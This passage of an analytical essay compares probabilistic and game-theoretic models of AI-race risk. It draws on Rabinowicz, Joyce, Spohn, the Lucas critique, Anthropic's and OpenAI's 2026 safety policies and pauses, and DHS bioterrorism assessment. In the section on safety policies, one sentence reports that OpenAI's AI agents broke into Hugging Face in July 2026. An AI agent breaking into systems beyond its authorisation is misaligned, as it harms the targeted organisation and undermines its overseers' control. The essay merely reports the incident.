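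Rabinowicz's more general reply seems stronger to me than his point about packages would suggest on its own.

A bet can't measure a probability if offering the bet changes it. If a regulator is offered a big enough prize for passing a rule, the prize is a bribe, and the regulator's response shows what it would take to buy its vote rather than how likely it was to pass the rule beforehand. Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than they look, according to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019). This answers the objection about bets, but not Spohn's complaint that the probabilities are useless.

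Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, accepts part of that complaint but still thinks that decision-makers need beliefs about their own acts. In the passages that Liu and Price quote, he agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions help explain how deliberation leads to action. As the regulator comes to see the rule as the better option, it grows more confident that it will choose the rule, and when it becomes certain, it has decided. The regulator needs no prior evidence for this belief, because holding the belief makes it true.

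Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, since Joyce calls a belief what others would call a half-formed intention. They also imagine a man whose phone assistant predicts his choices from his records. He has probabilities for his current options if the assistant's probabilities count as part of his own state of mind, but otherwise he may not.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the thesis is false. If someone is choosing between two jobs and one employer adds $10,000 to the salary, they will naturally think they have become more likely to take that job, even though they haven't decided. He also objects that the ban spreads to other events. Someone who has no probability for going to Iraq on holiday can't have one for their wife worrying, given that she will worry if and only if they go.

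### A government reading odds on its own regulation

Spohn had already accepted that the ban spreads, and he gives the algebra. If an event depends on an act, then the event's overall probability and its two conditional probabilities fix the probability of the act. In the toy model, a regulator that reads all three figures can recover the forecast of its own behaviour:

(4.8 − 4) / (4.8 − 2.8) = 0.4

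The regulator therefore can't adopt the 4 per cent as its own estimate without also adopting a 40 per cent chance that it will pass the rule. While deciding, it should compare 2.8 per cent with 4.8 per cent and ignore the 4. This holds whoever is right about the betting argument, because Joyce agrees that the probability of an act is no reason for or against doing it. A minister who says "we probably won't regulate, so there's no point in drafting a rule" is making the mistake Joyce describes.

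Once the regulator has decided, it can make a forecast. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision, like a prediction, gives people a view of their own future, but that this view rests on their reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely. An emergency-planning ministry in the same government that has no say over the rule can use the 4 per cent figure as any outsider would.

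A probability for "regulation" may also cover more than the regulator's decision. Spohn's ban applies only to things that the model puts fully under the decider's control. Suppose that the 0.4 is really a 0.5 chance that the regulator adopts the rule, multiplied by a 0.8 chance that the courts uphold it. The regulator should drop the 0.5 but keep the 0.8. If it adopts the rule, the chance of catastrophe is then

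0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 3.2 per cent

and not 2.8. An analyst who publishes only the 0.4 leaves the regulator unable to make this correction.

Governments can also predict their own later decisions, and Spohn, Levi and Joyce all allow such predictions. Spohn's example is someone who says they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that they are unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice. In the same way, "we are unlikely to regulate next year" could mean that the government doesn't expect an accident or new evidence that would justify a rule, though it would be an odd thing to say if the government were already considering a bill.

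A regulator deciding on a rule today should ask whether it will still be paying for inspectors in three years. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on using predictions about one's own choices in deliberation, but holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed agent would do still matters to some extent. So a regulator that expects to neglect enforcement can plan for that, but it shouldn't treat its own neglect as something outside its control.

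### Forecasts, policy effects and budgets

Barrett and Baum suggest that a model like theirs, once it has numbers, could be used for risk analysis, forecasting and decision analysis. The probability that the developer races must meet a different standard for each use.

A forecast of the outcome only needs the 0.5 to be right overall. It doesn't matter whether developers race out of greed, fear or habit, and an expert who has watched them react to regulators may already have allowed for those reactions in the estimate.

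Predicting the effect of a policy is harder. The regulator needs to know how often the developer would race with the rule and how often without it. If governments have mostly passed such rules where developers were already cautious, past frequencies may exaggerate the difference, as they did for the ban on racing. The 4 per cent forecast could still be accurate.

Allocating resources means comparing several policies, each of which may change the developer's behaviour differently. Suppose the regulator can afford either inspectors, who would cut the probability of racing from 0.5 to 0.4, or research that would cut the safeguards' failure rates by a quarter. Inspectors would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 4 to 3.6 per cent. Research would reduce it to 3 per cent if the probability of racing stayed at 0.5. But better safeguards make racing less dangerous, so the developer might become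 more likely to race. If the probability of racing rose to 0.7, research would also leave the risk at 3.6 per cent, and if it rose any further, inspectors would reduce the risk more.

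## A worked comparison: the same race with probabilities and with choices

The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in the last example was a guess about how a developer would react to better safeguards. An analyst who knows what developers want can work out their reaction instead of guessing it. The example below uses invented numbers to do this for two laboratories, A and B, and then models the same race with chance nodes only.

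### Two laboratories

Each laboratory either races or takes care, and has to choose before it can see what the other has done. The probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both take care, 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both race. A laboratory that races alone wins a prize worth 10, and its rival gets nothing. If both race or both take care, they have equal chances of winning, so each expects 5. A catastrophe costs each laboratory L, whoever caused it:

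payoff = expected prize − L × probability of catastrophe

Suppose L is 55. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 10 − 55 × 0.10 = 4.5. Each cell below shows A's payoff, then B's.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3.9, 3.9 | −5.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −5.5 | −6, −6 |

If B takes care, A gets 4.5 by racing and 3.9 by taking care. If B races, A does better to take care, because racing too would add 5 to its expected prize, but the extra risk would subtract 5.5. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, one in which only A races and one in which only B does, and the risk is 10 per cent in both.

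There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each laboratory races just often enough to leave the other indifferent. If B races with probability p, A expects

racing: 4.5(1 − p) − 6p = 4.5 − 10.5p

taking care: 3.9(1 − p) − 5.5p = 3.9 − 9.4p

These are equal when 1.1p = 0.6, so p is 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The risk is then

(25/121) × 2% + (60/121) × 10% + (36/121) × 20% = 11.3%

Neither laboratory has to choose at random. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, discusses a similar game in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other can't see. As that variation shrinks, the players' behaviour approaches the randomised equilibrium. For example, A might race in years when its investors are impatient, and its choices would look random to B.

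This equilibrium is fragile, though. If A comes to think that B races slightly less than 6/11 of the time, A's best response is to race every time, and B's best response to that is to take care. Laboratories that keep adjusting to each other could easily end up with only one of them racing. The randomised equilibrium is still the most useful for this comparison, because a chance-node model fits it perfectly.

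### An exact forecast and two wrong predictions

Suppose an analyst has watched many rounds of this race and represents each laboratory's choice by a chance node. Each node gives racing a probability of 6/11, and no arrow connects the nodes. The model gives every combination of choices the same probability as the game does, so its forecast of 11.3 per cent is exact.

A regulator now makes a rule that binds A to take care. To predict the effect, the analyst sets A's variable to "takes care" and leaves B's table alone. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) describes the same procedure for models made of equations. B still races with probability 6/11, so the predicted risk is

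(5/11) × 2% + (6/11) × 10% = 6.4%

In the game, B knows that A can no longer race, and its best response is to race, so the risk is 10 per cent. The rule lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points, and the chance-node model overstates that benefit nearly fourfold. If only one laboratory had already been racing, the rule would have achieved nothing, because either A was already the careful one or B would race in its place.

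Suppose the regulator drops the rule and passes a liability law that raises L from 55 to 70 for both laboratories. If the other laboratory takes care, racing now yields 3 and taking care yields 3.6. If the other races, racing yields −9 and taking care yields −7. Taking care is better in both cases, so both laboratories take care and the risk falls to 2 per cent. The chance-node model has no variable for L, so its probabilities stay at 6/11 and its estimate at 11.3 per cent.

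| Policy | Risk in the chance-node model | Risk in the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| A must take care | 6.4% | 10% |
| L rises to 70 for both | 11.3% | 2% |

The model underestimates the risk under the rule and overestimates it under liability. A regulator that used the model to choose between them would pick the rule and end up with five times the risk it would have under liability.

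If L rises to 60 for A alone, A still races with probability 6/11, because in the randomised equilibrium A's probability depends on B's payoffs, which haven't changed. B's probability falls to 1/6, the new value that leaves A indifferent, and the risk falls to 7.9 per cent. An analyst who remembers that liability affects behaviour could easily lower A's probability instead of B's.

Tsebelis found the same pattern in a game between drivers and the police. Drivers want to speed when no police are around, and the police want to patrol only when drivers speed, so in the only equilibrium both sides randomise. With a higher fine, drivers speed as often as before and the police patrol less. Tsebelis thinks the same is true of regulated industries, where higher fines would reduce inspections instead of violations. He uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as if it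 were the weather.

His evidence that fines don't deter is weak, because the 1978 review he relies on found only that there was too little evidence to confirm a deterrent effect, not that there is none. The result also depends on both sides continuing to randomise. If L rose to 70 for A alone, A would stop racing altogether, B would race, and the risk would be 10 per cent, the same as under the rule.

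### The missing arrow

The model was wrong about the rule because it left out B's dependence on the rule, not because it used a chance node for B. The analyst can fix this by adding a node for the rule and drawing an arrow from it to B's choice. B's table then gives a probability of racing of 6/11 if A is free to choose and 1 if the rule binds A. With this change, the model gives 11.3 per cent without the rule and 10 per cent with it, the same as the game.

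A plain arrow from A's choice to B's also works for the rule, if the table has B race whenever A takes care and hold back whenever A races. But it makes the original forecast wrong, because exactly one laboratory would race in every round and the risk would be 10 per cent instead of 11.3. Without the rule, B can't see A's choice and so can't react to it. With the rule, B changes its behaviour because it knows that A has to take care.

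*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made after the players have settled on their strategies from those the players learn of before choosing, which in effect change the game slightly. The 6.4 per cent figure would be right for the first kind, for example if someone secretly made A take care, because B would carry on as before. Regulators normally publish their rules, so 10 per cent is the relevant figure.

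The chance-node model makes no such error when B's choice doesn't depend on what A does. If L is 40, each laboratory does best by racing, whatever the other does, and an analyst who has watched them will assign each a probability of 1 of racing. Binding A then reduces the risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent in both the chance-node model and the game.

The analyst couldn't have found the missing arrow by studying past races. In 121 typical rounds of the randomised equilibrium, B races in 30 of the 55 where A takes care and in 36 of the 66 where A races. Both fractions are 6/11, so A's conduct seems not to affect B's. Many methods for learning a network from data assume that variables that look independent have no causal link, which Vonk and colleagues note is a strong assumption. More past rounds wouldn't help, because the rule wasn't in force in any of them.

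Drawing arrows between the laboratories' choices also creates a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. B would react if a rule bound A, and A would react if a rule bound B, so the analyst needs an arrow each way. Even if loops were allowed, tables in which each laboratory races exactly when the other doesn't would leave out the equilibrium in which both randomise.

Arrows that start from the rules avoid the loop, but the analyst then has to enter the laboratories' reactions to every rule by hand, and the 1 in B's table came from solving the game. Game diagrams don't need loops, because the mutual dependence comes in when the analyst solves for an equilibrium. *Discovering Agents* (2022), for instance, considers only causal games whose graphs have no loops.

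### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Governments relied on large statistical models of the economy, with equations for household spending, business investment and so on. Forecasters estimated the equations from past data and used them to predict the next few quarters and to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas praised the forecasts but argued that good forecasts were no evidence that the models could compare policies.

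Lucas's reasoning, now known as the Lucas critique, is that the equations describe decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. When the policy changes, people who notice will expect something different and decide differently, so the estimated equations no longer hold, however well they fitted the past. In the example, 6/11 is an estimate of this kind.

One of Lucas's own cases is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The leading study at the time, by Hall and Jorgenson, treated changes in the credit as permanent, but governments often want such a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their purchases forward. A firm that expects the credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. Its machines will also hold their value better, because next year's buyers will have to pay the full price for new ones. In Lucas's model, the boost to firms' desired stock of equipment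 when the credit comes in is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

Here r is the annual cost of capital and d is the rate at which equipment wears out. If there is no credit this year, q is the probability that there will be one next year. If there is a credit this year, p is the probability that it continues. Lucas sets r at 0.14 and d at 0.15. For a credit that nobody expected but everyone thinks is permanent, q is 0 and p is 1, and the expression comes to 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after about five, q is 0.2 and p is 0:

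1 + 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.31

This is about 4.5 times as large. In the extreme case, where the credit is always brief but returns almost at once, the ratio is about seven. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to lower the 4.5 ratio somewhat. He still thought the standard estimates could be several times too low.

The error doesn't always go in that direction. When Lucas applied the standard method to a steadily growing supplement to household income, it could overestimate or underestimate the extra spending, depending on the parameters. In his third case, data from a period of steady average inflation can show a reliable link between higher inflation and higher output, because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. If a government permanently raises inflation to exploit the link, sellers come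 to expect it and output doesn't rise. The link looks stable only until someone tries to use it, much as B's 6/11 looks stable until a rule binds A.

Lucas concluded that analysts can hope to predict responses to a rule that everyone understands in advance, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. For the two laboratories, this favours a published rule over case-by-case pressure on A. An analyst can work out what B will do if B knows that A can't race, but not if B has to guess.

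Economists still treat the critique as a limit on their methods, though some think it matters less for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper and Zha's argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest policy change, and that the old estimates remain usable until then. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the critique's importance depends on whether people see a change as a disturbance within the existing regime or as a new regime that alters how they decide. If A delays one launch for reasons of its own, B probably won't change its habits, but it might in response to a law.

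This defence seems weaker for AI laboratories than for households. A laboratory with one close rival has good reason to read a bill that would restrain it. A modest change can also have a large effect once the laboratories notice it. If only one laboratory is racing and L rises from 62 to 63, taking care becomes its better choice, and the risk drops from 10 to 2 per cent.

Some experimental evidence supports modelling people's reactions. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) used data from a laboratory game to estimate the long-term effect of changing the players' payoffs. A method that modelled how the players chose and adapted had a mean squared error of 0.045, compared with 0.185 for a naive method and 0.361 for difference-in-differences, a standard technique that compares how two groups change over time. This is only one dataset, and the most accurate method modelled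 how people actually play, without assuming an equilibrium, so the result supports allowing for reactions more than it supports the particular calculation used here for A and B.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a similar objection to AI laws that sort systems into risk classes. He argues that such laws treat developers as passive, when developers may split up or relabel a system to keep it out of a stricter class. He thinks no refinement of the risk models will fix this. He presents no data, and the example of the two laboratories suggests that he goes too far, since adding one arrow with the right numbers corrected the prediction about the rule. He also focuses on reactions that undermine regulation, whereas the liability law works only because the laboratories react to it.

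### Estimating again for each policy

A careful modeller can reply that, before predicting what the rule would do, one should ask the experts again how likely B is to race once the rule binds A, rather than carry the 6/11 over to a new policy. If they answer "almost certain", the chance-node model gives the right result. It also gives the right result for liability if the experts say that neither laboratory would race with L at 70.

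This is a good reply, and the example doesn't refute it. But it is demanding for the experts, who must first pay close attention to how the question is worded. "How likely is B to race if A takes care?" has two correct answers, 6/11 if A happens to take care and 1 if a published rule forces it to. An expert who has watched many races and hears the question in the first sense will give an accurate answer that makes the policy analysis wrong.

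The number of questions also grows quickly. If the regulator can adopt or reject each of four policies, there are 16 combinations. For each one, experts have to estimate the probability that A races, that B races if A does, and that B races if A doesn't. That makes 48 numbers for only two laboratories, mostly about situations that nobody has experienced. Vonk and colleagues point to established methods for getting probability tables from experts when there is no data, but experts using these methods would still have no experience of a law that has never existed. Lucas saw the same difficulty with an American investment credit introduced in 1962, which was so new that it was hard to tell what firms had expected the government to do next.

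Without such experience, an expert would probably have to think about what B stands to gain from racing and what it expects A to do. The game sets out the same reasoning, but the expert does it privately and reports only the result. If two experts give B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, a reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether they disagree about the size of the prize or one of them forgot that B would hear about the rule.

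Writing the game down makes these assumptions explicit, and the analyst can then use a few inputs to assess any policy that works by changing the payoffs or removing an option. The analyst still needs values for the prize and for L. The result is sensitive to L, since both laboratories race if it is below 50 and neither does if it is above 62.5. Between those values there are three equilibria, and the analyst also needs to know which one the laboratories are in. An analyst who is unsure about L can make it a chance node in a diagram where both laboratories have decision nodes.

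## Evidence that developers and governments react to one another

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and the societies that govern them choose to do. He rejects some people's picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

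The two-laboratory example needs the narrower premise that one developer's choice depends on what the others choose. If laboratory B would race 6/11 of the time whatever A did, a chance node with no arrow from A would be enough to represent B's choice.

Developers can also act alike without reacting to one another. An accident or an election might push them all in the same direction, or each might make an easy promise because it looks good. Analysts can't change one company's conduct and hold everything else constant to see how its rivals respond, so they have to rely on what companies have written down, when they acted and what they gave up by acting.

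### Conditions in safety policies

Until 2026, Anthropic promised in its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that promise with ones that depend on what its competitors do.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
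|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

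("Highly capable" originally meant able to squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.)

The table has no row for the case in which competitors are close and some are careless, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the world could end up less safe. This only partially describes its best response to its rivals, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

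The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to another developer's release. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable protections, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

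Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 80 per cent. An attacker blocked by OpenAI's model can use the rival's instead, so OpenAI might argue that lowering its rate to 85 per cent would add very little risk. It couldn't go below 80 per cent. The developer with the weakest safeguards would set a floor for the others, who could all weaken theirs some way towards it.

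When OpenAI announced the framework, it put the clause more bluntly, saying "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been revising the framework since its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

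These clauses give rivals' conduct as the reason for acting, so a common cause can't easily explain them. But they are statements of intent, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it was worried about, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

Clauses about rivals could also be excuses for a company that meant to keep going regardless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the new policy's authors at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions already said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter replies that the old policy read as unconditional and that the change is "massive". Either way, if Anthropic had a clear lead and still didn't slow down for safety, an excuse would be the better explanation for the new text.

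### Doing less alone than one asks of everyone

Better evidence of dependence comes from a company that asks all developers to take a precaution but takes a weaker version when acting alone. Anthropic wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, it has meanwhile adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company, precaution and date are the same in both cases, but only the law would make rivals wait too.

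This evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic's fourteen-day wait may just be a trial, and a company can safely recommend an expensive rule if it doubts that legislators will pass it. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic lengthened its wait after a rival adopted one.

In its safety policy, Anthropic also promises less than it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help a well-resourced team create new biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that the whole industry go further, probably to about level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND.

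The level of security that Anthropic recommends also depends on other people's choices. Anthropic says developers should be able to keep out the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. For the most capable models, it adds that parties bound by such a regime needn't treat each other as threats. A treaty that brought in another state could therefore reduce what each developer has to spend on protecting its models from theft. An analyst who held security spending constant while estimating the treaty's effect would miss this.

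### Pledges and proposals

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, coordination between governments and companies, and international cooperation. Asianet Newsable lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among his supporters. The news agency ANI reported at the time that Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let such evaluators in.

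OpenAI's pledge to match a named rival is about as explicit as a reaction can be. But both companies had just had a summer of security incidents, and either might have invited evaluators anyway to reassure the public. Making a pledge is also easier than letting evaluators read internal data and report on it, so OpenAI's conduct after they arrive is better evidence than its announcement.

A second exchange probably involved little reaction, despite its timing. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with principles for legislation. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) takes the timing from the news site TechCrunch. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier,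 as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes. Amodei's sequel may have affected when OpenAI published, but it can't have prompted the ideas in Pachocki's essay.

The content of OpenAI's statement is more informative than its timing. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that developers who take more precautions don't lose out to those who take fewer. The two laboratories face the same problem, because a careful one gives up the prize to a rival that races.

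The companies would need a way to check on each other. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and according to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A company can only react to what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs may currently be quite inaccurate.

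Amodei also claims that good practices spread through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. An outsider could check this by comparing when other companies adopted practices that candidates did and didn't mention. So far the only evidence is the word of Amodei, a chief executive with an interest in the claim. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that some candidates may praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence, because Anthropic is racing towards it too.

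### Pauses and delays

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 look mainly like responses to its own problems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's tests couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the need for stronger safeguards to those tests and to the Hugging Face break-in, not to anything a competitor did.

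In September, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes both decisions to the company's own safety standards.

OpenAI emphasises that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A developer that takes its rivals into account could still pause in these circumstances, as could one that ignores them. In the example of the two laboratories, when a catastrophe lowers each one's payoff by 55, the best response to a racing rival is to take care. To find out whether rivals influenced the pause, an analyst would have to compare OpenAI's responses to similar incidents when it was ahead and when it was behind.

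Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He denied that any particular incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that six weeks is a lot, because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

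Anthropic delayed even though its rivals were so close that it could hardly claim the "significant lead" that would oblige it to delay under its own policy. An analyst who had modelled the company only from its written promises would have underestimated the probability of a delay.

There are several possible reasons for the delay:

- **OpenAI's pause.** If OpenAI had already lost time, Anthropic could afford to lose some too. Amodei didn't give this as a reason.
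- **Politics.** The Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under Republicans who shared President Trump's dislike of regulation. A company expecting new rules has reason to look careful and to help write them. This would be a common cause, since OpenAI faced the same Congress.
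- **Public relations.** Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only 11 days earlier. They rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so the delay evidently didn't frighten investors, although other news may have moved the price. Both companies also kept releasing advanced models after promising to slow down, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. Anthropic had released two that month.

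The delay may yet provide a better test. Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. If a rival releases a much stronger model and Anthropic then starts training with its safety goals unmet, that would suggest that rivals' progress limits how long it is willing to wait. If Anthropic extends the delay instead, its own standards would be the better explanation.

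### How developers adapt to rules

There is good evidence that regulation changes what developers write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on amounts of computing power specified in law, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not. Anthropic also addresses the California law's definitions in separate compliance documents.

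These documents don't show whether the companies also behave differently. Paz predicts that companies will get better at satisfying formal requirements while the harm moves somewhere less visible. A separate set of documents for regulators would fit this prediction, but it would also fit a company that already exceeds the legal minimum and needs to prove it. It would be much stronger evidence for Paz if the computing power used to train models clustered just below the legal threshold.

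A company can adapt to its own rules too. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company a reason not to make that declaration. Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as one argument for rewriting the policy.

The rewrite leaves some of the incentive in place, because the promises about competitors still apply only to "highly capable" models and Anthropic decides which models those are. It has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July version, a model can qualify if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. Steady or slowing progress doesn't meet this test, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic presents these changes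 as clarifications of a threshold that has proved hard to define.

In the autumn, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic's own test differs in that it covers capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate so far. But the two measures are close enough that the company's judgement could decide whether the threshold has been reached. A risk model that treats "the developer declares a dangerous capability" as a neutral measurement would therefore misrepresent a decision by the developer.

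### Rivalry between states

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about the danger of a fast race between the United States and China for AI that could match humans at most tasks. Brundage argues that rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, and that companies are already visibly doing so. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do is the greater danger, so a quicker and more open race might be more stable.

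Both arguments depend on governments reacting to each other. Karl Mueller adds that they react to what they believe, which may be false. For example, a state might attack because it wrongly fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. These are plausible accounts of what governments have reason to do, but they are weaker evidence than a dated case of one government changing its decision when a rival changed its own.

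Developers do cite rivalry with China among their reasons. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If he means it, faster Chinese progress would shorten the delays he is willing to accept, and an agreement that slowed China would lengthen them.

Domestic politics explains American regulation more simply than competition with China does. Before concluding that this competition drives Trump's resistance to regulation, an analyst would want to see the resistance weaken as the American lead grew. An election result is easier to treat as a background condition, since voters have many other concerns. The laws that follow are harder to treat this way, because AI companies are trying to shape them. Amodei, for example, intends to make lobbying for legislation a priority.

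### Strategic choices and background conditions

| Choice | What it seems to depend on | Treatment the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A developer accepts a long delay or an expensive safeguard | Whether rivals do the same | Strategic |
| A developer protects its models from theft | Who else is bound by safety rules, and its own incidents | Strategic at the highest levels of security |
| A developer classifies its models under a rule | What the rule would then require | Strategic towards the regulator |
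| A developer pauses briefly after an incident | The incident and its own tests | Background condition |
| A developer endorses a rival's proposal | The rival, or pressure on both | Unclear |
| A government sets the pace of AI for fear of another state | The other state's expected progress | Strategic, but mostly on theoretical grounds |
| Voters change the majority in Congress | Many issues besides AI | Background condition |

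An analyst can treat a brief pause as a background condition because they can estimate how often incidents happen and how often developers stop work afterwards. That estimate would be much less reliable for a year-long pause, which would give rivals only a few months behind time to overtake the developer that paused.

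## The dispute over terrorists' choices in risk assessment

Several years before Barrett and Baum published their model of AI catastrophe, American risk analysts argued about whether to assign probabilities to terrorists' choices. Terrorists can react to a government's defences, much as a developer can react to a rule. The argument began with a bioterrorism assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006.

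### An event tree for bioterrorism

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, so that the government could decide which defences to pay for. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Twenty-seven were natural, and the other was a strain of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

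The ranking came from an event tree, a risk network that starts from one event and branches forward into the events that could follow. This one started with a terrorist group's decision to attack. Later branches included which target and biological agent the group would choose and whether it could obtain the agent. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities for both the terrorists' decisions and the technical steps. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path and weighted the result by the harm at the end.

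DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to review the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found many faults, including mathematical mistakes and the way the assessment represented terrorists.

The National Research Council objected that terrorists observe American defences and choose accordingly. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist group can switch biological agents if it learns that the government has stockpiled a vaccine against the one it planned to use. The committee concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended that DHS model terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing their own objectives, and that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

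The committee objected to relying exclusively on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions, but not to probability itself. It wanted other models in addition to event trees. Several of its complaints were unrelated to terrorists' choices. For example, it thought the disease models were too detailed for the available data. Its advice to stop using the assessment is therefore only partly a criticism of chance nodes.

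Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, also argue that before 11 September 2001 experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aeroplanes as weapons. Multiplying the two, they say, would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weak, because any attack looks improbable if an analyst describes it in enough detail. If there are 1,000 possible plots, at most one of which will happen, and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack is still 10 per cent. An event tree gives the right total as long as the analyst adds up the probabilities of the branches.

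### The case for keeping the probabilities

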